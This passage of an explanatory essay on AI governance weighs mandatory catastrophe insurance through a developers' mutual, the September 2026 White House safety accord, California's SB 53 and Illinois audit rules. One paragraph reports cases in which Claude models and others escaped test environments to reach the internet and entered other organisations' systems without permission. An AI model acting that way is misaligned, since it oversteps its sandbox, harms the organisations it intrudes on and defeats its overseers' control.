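But Trout doesn't think it will happen without a change in the law. Some insurers in other industries have charged too little for risks in order to win business, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information. This is much the same problem as the lenient evaluator. Trout would prefer a law that makes the major developers insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised *mutual*, an insurer that its clients own together. The law would also ban insurers owned entirely by the one company they cover.

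Members of a mutual insurer pay for each other's accidents, so they have good reason to watch each other closely. They also can't leave for a more lenient insurer. But a single insurer lacks the variety that Hadfield and Clark hoped for, and if it overlooked a risk, every developer would be affected.

The size of the possible losses is a more basic limit. A disaster that would do a trillion dollars of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has an expected harm of $1 billion a year. An insurer with $20 billion can't pay out more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $20 million a year, or 2 per cent of the expected harm. If it cares only about money, it will spend no more than $20 million a year on prevention. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to make a claim, so the insurer would pay nothing.

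American nuclear law splits large losses into layers. A reactor's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance, and all the owners share the cost of a bigger accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. A similar scheme for AI could give developers a strong interest in each other's safety, but it would not make them or their insurer bear the full cost of an engineered pandemic.

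Insurance also depends on liability, so it fits badly with Ball's full protection from lawsuits over misuse. A developer that victims can't sue has little to insure against. The weaker version, with a shield that stops at $500 million, would fit much better, because certification would cover ordinary misuse and the mutual would concentrate on larger losses.

### What companies and states are doing now

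The White House accord of September 2026 has outside evaluators but no licences. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board should also have met by then.

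The auditors will therefore start a month before the minimum standards must be in place. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the companies being audited will help write the standards as well as choose their auditors. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements.

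Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. An auditor could still usefully check whether each company's monitoring would now catch such an incident quickly. But the accord contains none of the safeguards that worked in Gujarat, so a favourable report from an auditor hired on these terms would be fairly weak evidence.

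California's SB 53 requires even less outside checking. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* explains that large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The law does not require developers to use any. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argues that without a firm requirement for outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly blatant cases.

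The Carnegie study is more favourable. Singer and colleagues say that governments may fix bad rules in place if they act too early, but leave the public exposed if they wait. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. But they also conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and has to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Ball concedes a related weakness in private audits, which would at first mostly check whether developers follow their own safety plans. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write better plans, and that auditors working inside the companies would learn how.

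Illinois goes further than California by requiring independent audits, according to *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Researchers could eventually compare what those audits reveal with what developers disclose under California's lighter rules. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new audit and reporting duties of this kind. Developers would follow one set of rules, but states would have less room to try different ways of finding failures.
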